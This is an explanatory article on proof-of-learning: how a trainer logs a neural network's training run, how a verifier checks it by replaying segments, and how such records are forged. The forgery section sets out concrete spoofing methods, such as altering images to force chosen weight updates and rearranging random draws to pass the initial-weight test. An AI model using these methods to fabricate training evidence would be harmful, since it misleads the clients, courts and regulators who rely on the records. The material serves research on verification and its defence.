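# Proof-of-learning: proving how a neural network was trained, how such proofs are forged, and what they are worth in bargaining

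## What has to be proved about a training run

Proof-of-learning is a family of methods that let someone who trained a neural network convince someone else that its weights came from a particular training run. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name and proposed that the trainer keep a log of the run and that a checker re-run parts of it. Other researchers have since forged such logs, improved the checking, and tried cryptography or special hardware in place of re-running. Below, the trainer is called the prover, the checker the verifier, and the log the training record.

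Outsiders can learn very little from finished weights about how a model was trained. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, sort model releases by what the developer discloses. An API release only lets outsiders send inputs and read outputs. An open-weight release adds the weights and the architecture. Only an open-training release adds the training data, the procedure and the settings, and even then outsiders have just the developer's word that these data and settings produced these weights. They could repeat the whole run to check, but that costs about as much as the original run.

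### One training step

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent. At each step the trainer draws a small random batch of examples, computes the average loss on it, and works out the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Every weight then moves a short way in the opposite direction:

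W_i = W_(i−1) − η · gradient

W_i stands for all the weights after step i, and η is the learning rate, a small number that the trainer sets. A weight of 0.500 with a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1 becomes 0.480. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and E epochs of S steps each make T = E · S steps. A set of 50,000 images in batches of 100 gives 500 steps per epoch, and 200 epochs give 100,000 steps. Each gradient depends on the current weights, so each step depends on every step before it.

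Developers of large models mostly use refinements of this rule. AdamW, a common one, scales the change to each weight by running averages of that weight's past gradients. These averages are the optimizer state, and nobody can resume a run from the middle without them. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used training library, tells users who want to resume training to save the optimizer state along with the weights. Liu and Sharma write a full training step as a function that takes the weights, the optimizer state and a batch of data, and returns new weights and a new optimizer state.

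A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, and of the optimizer state where the method needs it, at one point in the run. Trainers commonly save checkpoints anyway, so a record built from them adds little work. The number of steps between consecutive checkpoints is the checkpoint interval, k. To reproduce the training from one checkpoint to the next, a verifier also needs the data order (which examples went into which batch, and when) and the random seeds. A seed is the number from which a program generates its "random" choices, such as the initial weights and the shuffling of the data, so the same program with the same seed makes the same choices.

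In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for checking outsourced training, the client publishes the initial weights, the dataset, the training policy, the number of steps and a body of replay metadata before the provider starts. Together these settle the batch schedule, the optimizer, the update rule, the randomness and the numerical configuration. If the client leaves any of them open, the provider can choose it freely, and two honest runs can diverge.

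### Why two honest runs give different numbers

Even with everything on that list fixed, two different graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most training runs) will usually produce slightly different weights because of rounding. Computers store most non-integer numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after each operation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates this with a format that keeps three significant digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which the format stores as 1250.

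In that format, the sum of 1230, 4 and 4 depends on the order of addition. From left to right, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. Every rounding is correct, but the sums differ by 10. Real formats keep more digits and still have this defect. In an extreme example from the Thinking Machines essay, 0.1 + 10^20 − 10^20 comes to 0 from left to right, but to 0.1 if the two huge numbers cancel first. A white paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA gives a more ordinary example, in which the order changes the last digit of the sum of three numbers. Both answers comply with IEEE 754, the standard for this arithmetic.

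Training consists largely of long sums, because every entry in a matrix product is one. A GPU splits each sum among many small processors and then combines the partial results, and the software picks whichever split runs fastest on that chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that a single device typically repeats its results exactly, but two architectures need not use the same routine. In a test in the Thinking Machines essay, multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on one GPU gave identical bits every time. Some routines are exceptions because they add partial results in whatever order the processors finish. The only such routine that is both common in language models and slow to replace is used to compute gradients, so a training run may not repeat exactly even on the same machine unless the trainer accepts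 a slower routine.

These differences grow because each step starts from the result of the last. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, the same seed and the library's deterministic settings on, and the runs still diverged. Such models can have similar overall accuracy but give very different answers on particular inputs. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) says that deep learning is sometimes extremely sensitive to the order of additions. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that results may differ between releases, between platforms, and between a CPU and a GPU, even with identical seeds.

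A verifier who re-runs someone else's steps must therefore either accept any result within a tolerance δ of the logged one or find a way to make the two runs match bit for bit. A tolerance wide enough for an honest prover on different hardware also leaves room for forgery, and forgers have exploited this.

### Hashes and commitments

Much of what follows relies on cryptographic hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 32 bytes, called a hash, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. A commitment is a short published value, usually a hash, that fixes a dataset or a set of weights without revealing it. If outsiders could guess the contents and test their guesses, the prover mixes in a secret random string before hashing. When the prover later reveals the file, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the file is the same. To commit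 to many files at once, the prover builds a Merkle tree by hashing each file, then hashing the hashes in pairs, and repeating until a single hash, the root, remains. Publishing the root fixes every file in the tree, and the prover can show that one of 1,024 checkpoints belongs to it by supplying only ten other hashes. If two parties run the same training and get different roots, they can compare the hashes one level down, follow a branch that differs, and after ten comparisons reach a checkpoint where their results differ. Srivastava and colleagues build their scheme on this search. Rounding matters so much to them because two sets of weights that differ in one last digit have unrelated hashes, so without exact agreement two honest parties would always seem to be in dispute.

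A commitment fixes a training record at a given date but doesn't show that the record is true, since a prover can commit to an invented record as easily as to a real one. It does prevent the prover from changing the record after learning which parts the verifier wants to see. In Su and colleagues' protocol, the provider commits to the final weights and all the evidence before a random draw decides which stretches of the run to audit.

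### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Srivastava and colleagues describe an education start-up that pays a provider to fine-tune (train further) a 70-billion-parameter language model on the start-up's curated data. The provider could add data that spread misinformation, plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only certain prompts set off), or save money by training less than agreed. A check that catches one of these may miss the others, and "prove how you trained it" could mean proving any of at least four claims.

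The first thing to prove is which examples went into training and which did not. The start-up wants proof of both. A regulator, a copyright holder, or a researcher who suspects that a model was trained on the test questions may care mostly about what was left out. Proving absence is different from proving presence, and Liu and Sharma treat the two as separate queries. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, separate computational integrity (the output really came from running this program on this input) from data integrity (the input really came from the source it names). Even data integrity, they note, does not make the source correct. A program can provably fetch a weather report from the right website, and the report can still be wrong. Similarly, a proof that the dataset with a given hash went into training does not show what the dataset contains or where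 its owner got it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls the verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the data".

The next claim covers the objective and procedure: which loss or reward the training optimized, with which optimizer and settings, and for how many steps. Clients who outsource training have the most obvious interest in it. Su and colleagues test for providers who drop part of each batch, reuse out-of-date gradients, compute at lower precision than declared, or tamper with the data as it enters training. Testing the returned model can miss such cheating, because benchmark scores are averages and a provider can do less computation than agreed or change a few chosen answers without moving them much. One attack that Su and colleagues built changed the targeted predictions while leaving overall benchmark performance nearly the same.

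A claim about compute states how much calculation went into the weights. A client who pays for a long run fears that the provider did too little, while a regulator whose rules start above some amount of compute, or a rival who has agreed to a mutual cap, fears that the developer did too much. Jia and colleagues' protocol addresses the client's worry: it is meant to ensure that forging a record takes at least as much computation as training would have. This establishes a minimum amount of compute, but it does not rule out further runs that the developer never recorded, which are the regulator's concern.

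The last thing to prove is precedence, meaning that the prover held the training history before anyone else could have made one up. This matters to an owner whose model has leaked or been stolen, and who has to persuade a court that the other party is the thief. Jia and colleagues have the prover sign the record and timestamp it or publish it in a public ledger, so that a copy made later can be identified as such. Correct training steps alone don't establish precedence, because someone who steals finished weights and trains them for a few more steps has a genuine record of those steps, and can claim that the starting point was a lucky random draw. Jia and colleagues therefore also require either a statistical test that the initial weights look like a random draw from the stated distribution, or a record of how those weights were trained.

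It is less clear what a party bargaining with an AI agent, or with the firm behind it, would want proved. It would mainly want to know the training objective, since an agent trained to extract the lowest price must be handled differently from one trained to close deals that both sides keep. It may also want to know what data was used, for instance to learn whether the data included records of its own past negotiations. Precedence is of little use to it unless ownership of the agent is in question.

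### Provenance facts and behavioural facts

All four claims are about how the weights were produced. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025), a survey of technical tools for governing AI, defines verification more broadly, as checking claims about a system's "development, behaviors, capabilities, and safety". It lists verifying training data, verifying compute workloads, verifying model properties and proof of learning as separate open problems. The separation is sensible because evidence about how a model was developed differs in kind from evidence about how it behaves.

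Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to buy parts. "The manufacturer trained this agent on 40,000 past negotiations, with a reward for money saved" is a provenance fact. It concerns the past, and a good enough training record could prove it. "This agent will honour a price it has agreed to, even if a cheaper offer arrives an hour later" is a behavioural fact. It concerns what the agent does or would do in a given situation, which depends on its weights and on the instructions and tools the manufacturer gives it. The supplier needs to know the behavioural fact but cannot infer it from the provenance fact. A reward for money saved might produce an agent that keeps its word, because suppliers who have been let down charge more next time. It might equally produce one that drops a deal whenever doing so saves money. The supplier also cannot infer the training from the behaviour, since many different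 training runs could produce an agent that honours its agreements.

The prover and verifier first agree on a claim specific enough that it could turn out false, such as "every batch came from the dataset with this hash" rather than "trained on safe data". The prover then records the run as it happens, including the data order and intermediate checkpoints, because nobody can recover these from the final weights. The verifier checks the record against the claim. Only then can anyone ask what a true claim about training gives them reason to expect from the agent.

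## Recording a training run and checking it by re-running steps

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) describes a way to check a training run by repeating all or part of it. Berghoff, then at Germany's federal office for information security, wanted to guard against poisoning, in which an attacker slips specially made examples into the training data. The prover puts the network's design, the training procedure, hashes of the data, the data order and the weights into a hash tree and signs the root. The verifier then repeats the run, or only the stretches between some of the checkpoints, and must get the same hashes. This works if training is deterministic, but on ordinary GPUs rounding differs from one machine to another, so the verifier would often reject an honest prover.

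The protocol Jia and colleagues published the following year also replays stretches of the run, but it accepts a result that is close enough to the logged one. Nearly all later work on proof-of-learning, including the attacks, starts from this protocol.

### What the prover records

Jia and colleagues define the training record as four lists, (W, I, H, A), each indexed by training step:

- W holds the weights. The prover saves them every k steps and leaves the entries in between blank.
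- I holds the indices of the examples that went into each batch.
- H holds hashes of those examples.
- A holds auxiliary information: the architecture, the loss, the optimizer, and hyperparameters (settings the trainer chooses, such as the learning rate) for every step.

The prover draws the initial weights W_0, splits the data into random batches at the start of each epoch, and adds to these lists after each training step. When training ends, it encrypts the record so that only the verifier can open it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp.

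The hashes in H commit the prover to the contents of its training examples. An index gives only an example's position in the dataset, so a prover who had committed only to indices could later put a different example in that position. It could publish invented weights first and then make up data that seem to lead to them. The hashes also let the prover keep its dataset private until someone disputes the model, and then hand over only the examples the verifier asks for.

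### What the verifier does

The verifier checks the signature, decrypts the record, and looks first at the initial weights. If the prover claims to have started from random weights, Jia and colleagues apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each layer. This test compares the distribution of the layer's weights with the distribution they were supposedly drawn from. The verifier rejects the record if any layer fails.

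They tried the test on two image classifiers. ResNet-20, a small network with about 270,000 weights, was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny training pictures in ten classes. ResNet-50, a much deeper network, was trained on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of pictures in a hundred classes. At least one layer no longer looked random at the 1% significance level after seven training steps on average for ResNet-20 and after a single step for ResNet-50. At that point the networks were still barely better than guessing, with 10.5% and 1.1% accuracy. So the test is good at detecting "initial" weights that someone has already trained in the ordinary way. Passing it shows only that the weights look random, not that the prover drew them at random.

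Most developers start from an existing model, whose weights would fail this test. The prover must then supply an earlier record that accounts for the starting weights, and that record may depend on an even earlier one. The chance that an honest chain of records passes is the product of each record's chance of passing. If five records would each pass 95% of the time, all five would pass together only 77% of the time. Jia and colleagues list this among the limits of the method.

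Next comes the replay. For a segment that starts at step t, the verifier:

1. checks the examples for that segment against the hashes in H;
2. loads the logged weights W_t;
3. runs the k logged steps with the logged batches and settings, which gives its own weights W′_(t+k);
4. measures the distance between W′_(t+k) and the logged W_(t+k), and rejects the record if the distance is greater than δ.

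A training step depends only on the current weights and optimizer state, the batch and the settings, so the verifier can start in the middle of the run. It can replay segments in any order, or several at once on different machines.

### Setting the tolerance

The distance in the last step is the reproduction error:

ε_repr(t) = d(W_(t+k), W′_(t+k))

Here d is usually the ordinary Euclidean distance: subtract one set of weights from the other, square every difference, add the squares, and take the square root. The tolerance has to be larger than the largest error an honest prover would produce. As an upper limit, Jia and colleagues use a reference distance, d_ref. They train two networks with the same architecture and data but different initial weights and a different batch order, and measure how far apart the finished weights are. Two networks that far apart should count as unrelated, so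 the tolerance has to satisfy

max ε_repr < δ < d_ref

This is what they measured, with each error given as a fraction of d_ref:

| | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distance d_ref | 71.4 | 58.2 |
| Largest error when replaying one step at a time | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Error when replaying the whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| Error for the whole run with deterministic library settings | 0.569 | 0.816 |

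Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, repeated the measurement of d_ref and got 71.5 and 58.1. They also report the lengths of the weight vectors, 55.5 and 44.6. Two vectors of length 55.5 at right angles would be 78.5 apart, and two of length 44.6 would be 63.1 apart. The measured distances are close to these, so the weight vectors of independently trained networks are nearly at right angles.

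In the row for the whole run, the verifier started from the prover's initial weights and used the same batches in the same order, yet after 200 epochs its model was still almost as far from the prover's ResNet-20 as from an unrelated one. Jia and colleagues explain this using entropy, which here measures how many different paths a run could take. If hardware adds a little independent noise at every step, entropy grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially. A verifier who checked only the start and end of a run could therefore learn almost nothing. Returning to a logged checkpoint every k steps discards the accumulated noise. The entropy argument assumes that the noise has the same distribution at every step, which Fang and colleagues call an oversimplification.

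The library's deterministic settings cut the error for ResNet-20 by about 40%, but they slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They made no difference for ResNet-50. Saving a checkpoint once per epoch (k = 390) did better on CIFAR-10 without slowing training or hurting accuracy. The learning rate had little effect in these tests until it reached 1, where training itself becomes unstable.

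For ResNet-20, then, δ could lie anywhere between about 0.07 and 71, at least for single steps. Most of that range is useless because one training step moves the weights by only a tiny fraction of d_ref. With a δ of 30, the verifier would accept a record in which no training had happened. Jia and colleagues suggest setting δ to the average size of a few gradient updates as a rule of thumb, or to a value fixed by law. But at k = 1 the rule of thumb makes the tolerance about as large as the step being checked, and forgers have exploited this. In experiments on the same two networks, Fang and colleagues set δ to 0.008 of d_ref, or about 0.57 for ResNet-20.

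A very small δ is also a problem, because an honest record has to pass every check. Suppose the verifier replays five segments in each of 200 epochs, and each honest segment has a 99.9% chance of passing. The chance that all 1,000 pass is 37%. The tolerance therefore has to exceed the largest honest error, not just the average error. Fang and colleagues prove that for any required rate of accepting honest steps, there is a smallest δ that achieves it. Nobody knows how to calculate that δ, because the noise depends on the prover's hardware and software, which are never quite the same as the verifier's.

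Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, divide the reproduction error, the distance between the recorded and replayed end points, by the average distance the weights moved during the segment in the record and the replay. If the weights moved 2.0 in both and the end points are 0.05 apart, the relative error is 2.5%. If the weights moved 0.04 in the record and 0.06 in the replay, and the end points are again 0.05 apart, the relative error is 100%. The verifier should reject this second segment, although a fixed tolerance of 0.5 would have accepted both.

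Any such rule reduces millions of differences to one number. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), a paper on how to check that a model has forgotten some of its data, points out that several different checkpoints can therefore fall within the same tolerance. Passing the check shows only that the logged weights are close to those the logged data produce, not that they came from that data.

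### The checkpoint interval and the cost of storage

The prover prefers a large k because the number of checkpoints to store is the number of steps divided by k. ResNet-20 with 4-byte weights takes up about 1.1 megabytes, and the run had 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in total. Saving every step would take about 84 gigabytes, while saving one checkpoint per epoch would take about 216 megabytes. Jia and colleagues also halve the storage by saving each weight in 2 bytes instead of 4, which they say adds very little error.

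Language models require much more storage. Suppose a model has 7 billion parameters, saved at 2 bytes each, and is trained with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages (its "moments") for every weight. If each average takes 4 bytes, the prover has to save 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 bytes per parameter, or 70 gigabytes per checkpoint. A thousand checkpoints take 70 terabytes. In a run of 500,000 steps, that means one checkpoint every 500 steps (k = 500), and saving every step would take 35 petabytes. A thousand copies of the weights alone would take only 14 terabytes, but a verifier couldn't resume training from them. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to hold training data, therefore includes the optimizer state in the record that a developer would hand over.

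Storing seventy terabytes costs little compared with training such a model. The verifier needs only the checkpoints at the two ends of each segment it replays, at most 140 gigabytes per segment, so the prover can avoid the inconvenience of sending everything.

Hashes can't replace the stored checkpoints, because the verifier needs the actual weights to measure how far they are from the replayed ones. Jia and colleagues decided against Merkle trees for this reason. But a prover can publish a hash of every logged checkpoint as a commitment, keep the files, and produce them on request. The verifier then checks that each file it receives matches its hash exactly and that the replayed weights are close to those in the file.

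A larger k has two drawbacks for the verifier. Noise builds up over more steps before each comparison, so δ has to be larger to accept honest runs, which lets less accurate forgeries pass. Each spot check also takes longer. If the verifier replays Q segments per epoch, it repeats Q · k / S of the original training work, where S is the number of steps per epoch. With S = 390 and Q = 5, that is 1.3% at k = 1 and 15% at k = 12. Saving one checkpoint per epoch requires the least storage from the prover, but each epoch is then a single segment, so checking a segment in every epoch means repeating the whole run.

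These conflicting interests are a reason to let the verifier choose k, as Fang and colleagues insist. A published attack on the protocol had assumed that the attacker could choose k. The attack stopped working on CIFAR-100 when Fang and colleagues reduced k and δ by a factor of ten.

### Which segments to check

The simplest rule is to pick the steps to re-run at random. Suppose a verifier checks each step independently with a probability of 1%. It would catch a single bad step 1% of the time. With 300 bad steps, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so it would catch the prover about 95% of the time. A verifier who checks only a small fraction of steps is therefore still likely to catch a prover who has to cheat in many places.

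This calculation only holds if the bad steps are spread out. Verifiers replay whole segments, and if all 300 bad steps lie in one segment, a verifier who checks 1% of segments catches the prover 1% of the time. What counts is the number of bad segments. Berghoff gives the formula: if a of the m segments are bad and the verifier checks v at random, the chance that the prover gets away with it is about

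(1 − a/m)^v ≈ exp(−a · v / m)

In his example, m is 2,500, v is 50 and a is 5, so the cheating goes unnoticed 90% of the time. If ten of a record's 1,000 segments are bad, the verifier would have to replay about 260 segments to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one. If only one is bad, it would have to replay 950 for the same chance.

Berghoff also noted that a prover could do a lot of damage with a single bad segment. The prover could record an ordinary number of steps for the segment but actually run many more, all on poisoned data. Replaying that segment would expose this, but until someone does, nothing confirms the number of steps.

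Jia and colleagues therefore prefer to check the most suspicious updates, a method they call top-Q verification. The verifier computes the distance between every pair of consecutive checkpoints, sorts these distances within each epoch, and replays the training between the Q pairs that are farthest apart. Honest updates tend to be small, because large ones make training unstable, while a forger who needs to reach someone else's weights with little computation will usually have to make a large update at some point.

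One test of proof-of-learning assumed a forger who had stolen a finished model. The forger briefly trains a new network from random weights to get a genuine start, trains the stolen model for one more epoch to get a genuine end, and joins the two records. Every update is genuine except the jump between them, which was about as large as d_ref and far larger than any real update. A verifier who re-runs the largest update in each epoch, 200 steps in all, finds the jump. A verifier who re-runs 200 of the 78,000 steps at random has a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

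Later attackers exploited top-Q's predictability. A prover who has the record and knows Q can work out exactly which segments the verifier will check. Berghoff had insisted that nobody should know this beforehand, since an attacker would put the changes in other segments. Jia and colleagues themselves noticed that a forger could raise the learning rate to make Q honest but very large updates in each epoch, and the verifier would use all its checks on them. They suggest a larger Q, some random checks as well, and periodic tests of the model's accuracy, which huge updates would probably ruin.

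Berghoff suggested a compromise in which the verifier draws segments at random but is more likely to pick those with unusually large changes. He also pointed out that an attacker can weaken this check by altering neighbouring checkpoints so that one large change becomes several medium ones. But the attacker then has more bad segments, so random checks are more likely to find one. A verifier that can check only some segments should probably check the largest updates first, then others drawn at random only after the prover has committed to the record.

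The chance of detection needed to deter a prover from lying depends on the consequences of getting caught. Choi and colleagues assume that a prover will lie only if it expects a high probability of getting away with it. A 10% risk of detection might deter a company that would lose its licence, but it would hardly deter an anonymous seller of compute who can open a new account the next day.

Spot checks can also show the verifier most of the training data, because the prover reshuffles the data each epoch and the checked batches contain different examples each time. Jia and colleagues give the fraction of the dataset that the verifier sees as 1 − (1 − Q · k / S)^E, where Q · k / S is the share of steps replayed and E is the number of epochs. With Q = 5, k = 1, S = 390 and E = 200, the verifier replays 1.3% of the steps and sees about 92% of the examples. Large language models usually train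 on most of their data only once or a few times, so the verifier would see a fraction much closer to the share of steps replayed.

### Why working backwards should cost as much as training

Checking would be pointless if someone who held only the finished weights could cheaply produce a record that leads to them. An obvious way to try is to run training in reverse: start from W_T, find weights W_(T−1) from which one training step leads to W_T, and carry on until the weights look like a random start. Jia and colleagues argue that this costs at least as much as training did. To undo one step, the forger has to solve

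W_(t−1) − W_t − η · ∇L(W_(t−1)) = 0

for the unknown W_(t−1), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. In ordinary training the trainer knows W_(t−1) and computes the gradient there once. In reverse, the unknown weights appear inside the gradient, and for deep networks no known formula isolates them. The forger has to guess, compute the gradient at the guess, see how far off the equation is, and guess again. Even a lucky first guess needs one gradient to confirm it, and computing the gradient is nearly all the work in a training step.

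In practice, reversing training steps took many guesses. On LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits, reversing 50 steps took at least ten times as many gradient computations as training had. With learning rates above 0.0001, the reproduction error rose sharply after a few steps, which limits how much work a forger can save by taking fewer, larger backward steps. On the two ResNets, reversing 50 steps gave errors of 0.048 and 0.016 of d_ref, compared with 0.001 and 0.002 for honest single steps.

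The reversed runs also failed to return to weights that looked randomly initialized. Jia and colleagues trained a network for 50 steps and then reversed 50 steps. On CIFAR-10, the lowest p-value among the layers averaged about 10^−28, so the initial-weight test would have rejected the record immediately.

This is decent evidence against one method of forgery, but Jia and colleagues only conjecture that reversing a run with numerical root-finding always takes at least as much computation as training. The reasoning gives a minimum amount of computation for each reversed step. It gives a minimum for the whole record only if the forged run has as many steps as the real one, and a forger can shorten the run, for example by using larger learning rates. The reasoning also doesn't apply to a forger who gets the intermediate checkpoints without solving the equation.

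Fang and colleagues trace the difficulty to an open problem in learning theory. A proof that forgery takes a lot of computation would have to show that knowing a run's final weights doesn't help a forger find a valid path to them with little computation. For some simple models the loss has a single minimum, so anyone who trains to the end reaches the same weights, with or without a stolen copy. Deep networks have many possible end points, and independent runs finish far apart, so a forger needs the stolen weights, but it is not known how much computation having them can save.

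### What to commit to, and when

Jia and colleagues consider a forger who wants to save compute, while Choi and colleagues consider a prover who has as much compute as it likes and wants to hide the data it used. Requiring a lot of compute for forgery doesn't protect against this prover. It must be infeasible for the prover to find a second dataset from which honest training would lead to the same final weights.

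Without further rules, such a record is trivial to forge, because the prover can declare that the final weights were the initial ones. The test for randomness blocks this, but Choi and colleagues say such tests are loose enough for a prover to pick a start that looks random and lies close to the target. A prover who controls the order and contents of the data can also choose or construct each batch so that the gradient moves the weights where it wants. Choi and colleagues propose fixing the initial weights and the data order in advance, so that the prover has no choice left once training begins.

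Before the first step, then, the prover should commit to:

- the training code, including library versions, and the type of hardware, because the tolerance depends on them;
- the hyperparameters for the whole run, including the learning rate at each step, the number of steps and the checkpoint interval;
- the dataset, as the root of a Merkle tree with its examples in a fixed order;
- the rule that turns a random seed into initial weights and batches.

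The seed should be chosen last, after the dataset is fixed, because a prover who already knows it can work out which positions in the dataset will land in which batch and fill them accordingly. Once the seed is fixed, the verifier can generate the initial weights from it and compare them with the prover's, instead of testing whether the prover's weights look random. Storing the seed in place of the initial weights also saves space, since the seed takes up a few bytes and the initial weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes.

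Neither side should choose the seed alone. A commitment stops the prover from changing its seed later, but the prover can still try many seeds first and commit to the one it likes. A verifier who chooses the seed can do the same, and some ways of misusing that choice affect how the model behaves. In the standard cryptographic solution, the prover picks a random number and publishes its hash, the verifier replies with a random number of its own, and the seed is the hash of both numbers together. Neither side knows the other's number when it picks its own. The prover could still drop the run if it dislikes the result and ask for another seed, so the verifier should keep a list of every seed it has helped to produce and expect an explanation for those that never led to a model.

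In the protocol of Jia and colleagues, the prover publishes its record after training ends. This is early enough to counter a thief who turns up later, but it doesn't stop a dishonest prover, who has the final weights before committing to anything and can write a record to fit them.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes monitoring large training runs by having the prover periodically report hashes of the hyperparameters, weight snapshots and sequence of training data during training. The prover then cannot revise an early checkpoint to fit a later one. A forged record of a supposed three-month run would also take three months to submit.

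Periodic reports alone are not enough, because the prover could finish a secret run first and then release invented checkpoints on schedule. A fresh seed at the start makes this much harder. The secret model started from different initial weights, so an honest run from the new seed would end about as far from it as any two independent runs end from each other. For ResNet-20 that distance is 71, while a single honest step can be replayed to within 0.07. To connect the new initial weights to the secret model's final weights, the prover would have to cover that distance with steps that training on the committed data doesn't produce. Fang and colleagues consider commitment a promising direction for this reason, though they warn that committing to the dataset needs particular care. A prover who commits to everything on time can still hide false steps in segments that nobody replays, or make them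 small enough to stay within δ.

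## How training records have been forged

Jia and colleagues count a forged record as a spoof only if it passes verification and takes less computation to make than honest training. Someone who steals a model and then retrains it at full cost has gained nothing from the theft. They distinguish four kinds:

- A retraining-based spoof reproduces the real trainer's record exactly.
- A stochastic spoof is a different record that ends in the same weights, and every step in it is one that training would really produce.
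- A structurally correct spoof has the right format and ends in the stolen weights, but at least one step is false. The verifier accepts it anyway.
- A distillation-based spoof is a genuine record for a different model that performs about as well as the stolen one.

The forger in this analysis has the finished weights, the architecture, the loss, the optimizer and the other settings. It also has the training data and can alter that data. It lacks the intermediate checkpoints, the batch order and the random seeds.

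Rounding noise rules out a retraining-based spoof on ordinary GPUs, and encryption and timestamps stop a forger from copying the owner's file. A verifier that replays the training can't detect a distillation-based spoof, because the forger really did train the second model. Fang and colleagues don't consider this kind. The attacks on replay described below try to produce the other two kinds of spoof.

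### Altering the data to fit invented checkpoints

In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) forged records within months of the protocol's publication. An adversarial example is an image with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier misread it. Zhang's team instead changed images so that training on them would move the weights as the forger wanted. The forger calculates how a slight change to each pixel would alter the weight update, adjusts the pixels, and repeats. This requires differentiating a gradient, which takes more computation than calculating the gradient itself.

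Their Attack 1 begins with honest training from random weights, but for far fewer steps than the owner used. The forger then alters the last batch until a single update covers the remaining distance to the stolen weights. The attack did not work. On CIFAR-10, it took about as much computing time as honest training (4,591 seconds against 4,607), but the forged record had a reproduction error of 0.28, compared with 0.033 for the honest record. These errors are in units of d_ref, the distance between two unrelated trained networks. On CIFAR-100, the error was 0.66 for the forged record and 0.33 for the honest one.

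Fang and colleagues couldn't get Attack 1 to converge either. They argue that altered images can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values, all whole numbers from 0 to 255, while an update to ResNet-20 has about 270,000 components. This argument is weakened because the forger can alter a whole batch, and 128 images have 393,216 pixel values, more than the number of components in the update. The failure is still well supported, since two groups tried the attack and neither could make it work.

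Attack 2 avoids the single large jump. The forger first needs initial weights that look random but lie close to the stolen ones. They draw as many random numbers as the model has weights, put the largest where the stolen model has its largest weight, the second largest where the stolen model has its second largest, and so on. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures only the distribution of the values, which rearranging doesn't change. A verifier who generates the initial weights from a jointly chosen seed would notice at once.

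The forger then spaces the checkpoints evenly between these initial weights and the stolen ones, with each less than δ from the next, and alters the images in each batch until the gradient is almost zero. In one test on CIFAR-10, at most twenty rounds of adjustment cut the average loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the size of the gradient from 61 to 0.12. When the verifier replays a segment, the weights hardly move from the first checkpoint. The second checkpoint is less than δ away, so the verifier accepts the segment, although no training led from one to the other.

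Zhang and colleagues call this a stochastic spoof. Fang and colleagues classify it as a structurally correct spoof, which fits Jia's definitions because the logged data do not produce the logged updates.

Each forged step takes one gradient computation plus ten rounds of adjustment. Zhang and colleagues count each round as three gradient computations, which makes 31 per step. The honest run took 78,000 steps with one gradient computation each, so on this count the forgery takes less computation if it has fewer than 78,000 / 31 ≈ 2,516 steps. Fang and colleagues timed the published code and estimated that a round takes as long as about 43 forward passes (a forward pass runs the network once without computing a gradient, and an ordinary training step takes as long as about three). On their count the limit would be about 540 steps. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and in Zhang and colleagues'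 timings on CIFAR-10 the forgery stayed faster than honest training up to about 4,000 steps.

Attack 3 saves time by adjusting all the batches of a segment together. The weights barely move within a segment, so a gradient computed at its start is nearly right for the rest of it. This adds an error that grows roughly with the square of k, and the forger has to leave room for it within δ. At k = 100 the forged record could in theory have 251,600 steps, three times as many as the honest one, and still take less time to produce. In practice a hundred batches didn't fit in the GPU's memory, which removed much of the time saving.

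A forged run with too few steps has hops between checkpoints that are too long to pass, and one with too many costs more than training. Zhang and colleagues found these ranges in which a forgery both passed and saved time:

| | Steps, Attack 2 | Steps, Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| ResNet-18, ten ImageNet classes | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

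The honest ImageNet run had 20,200 steps, so a verifier can't rely on forged runs being suspiciously short. It can't rely on periodic accuracy tests either, because Zhang and colleagues made a forged run's accuracy rise much as in a real one by adding large random disturbances to the early checkpoints and small ones to the later ones. Forging on the slowest of four GPUs took less time than honest training on the fastest.

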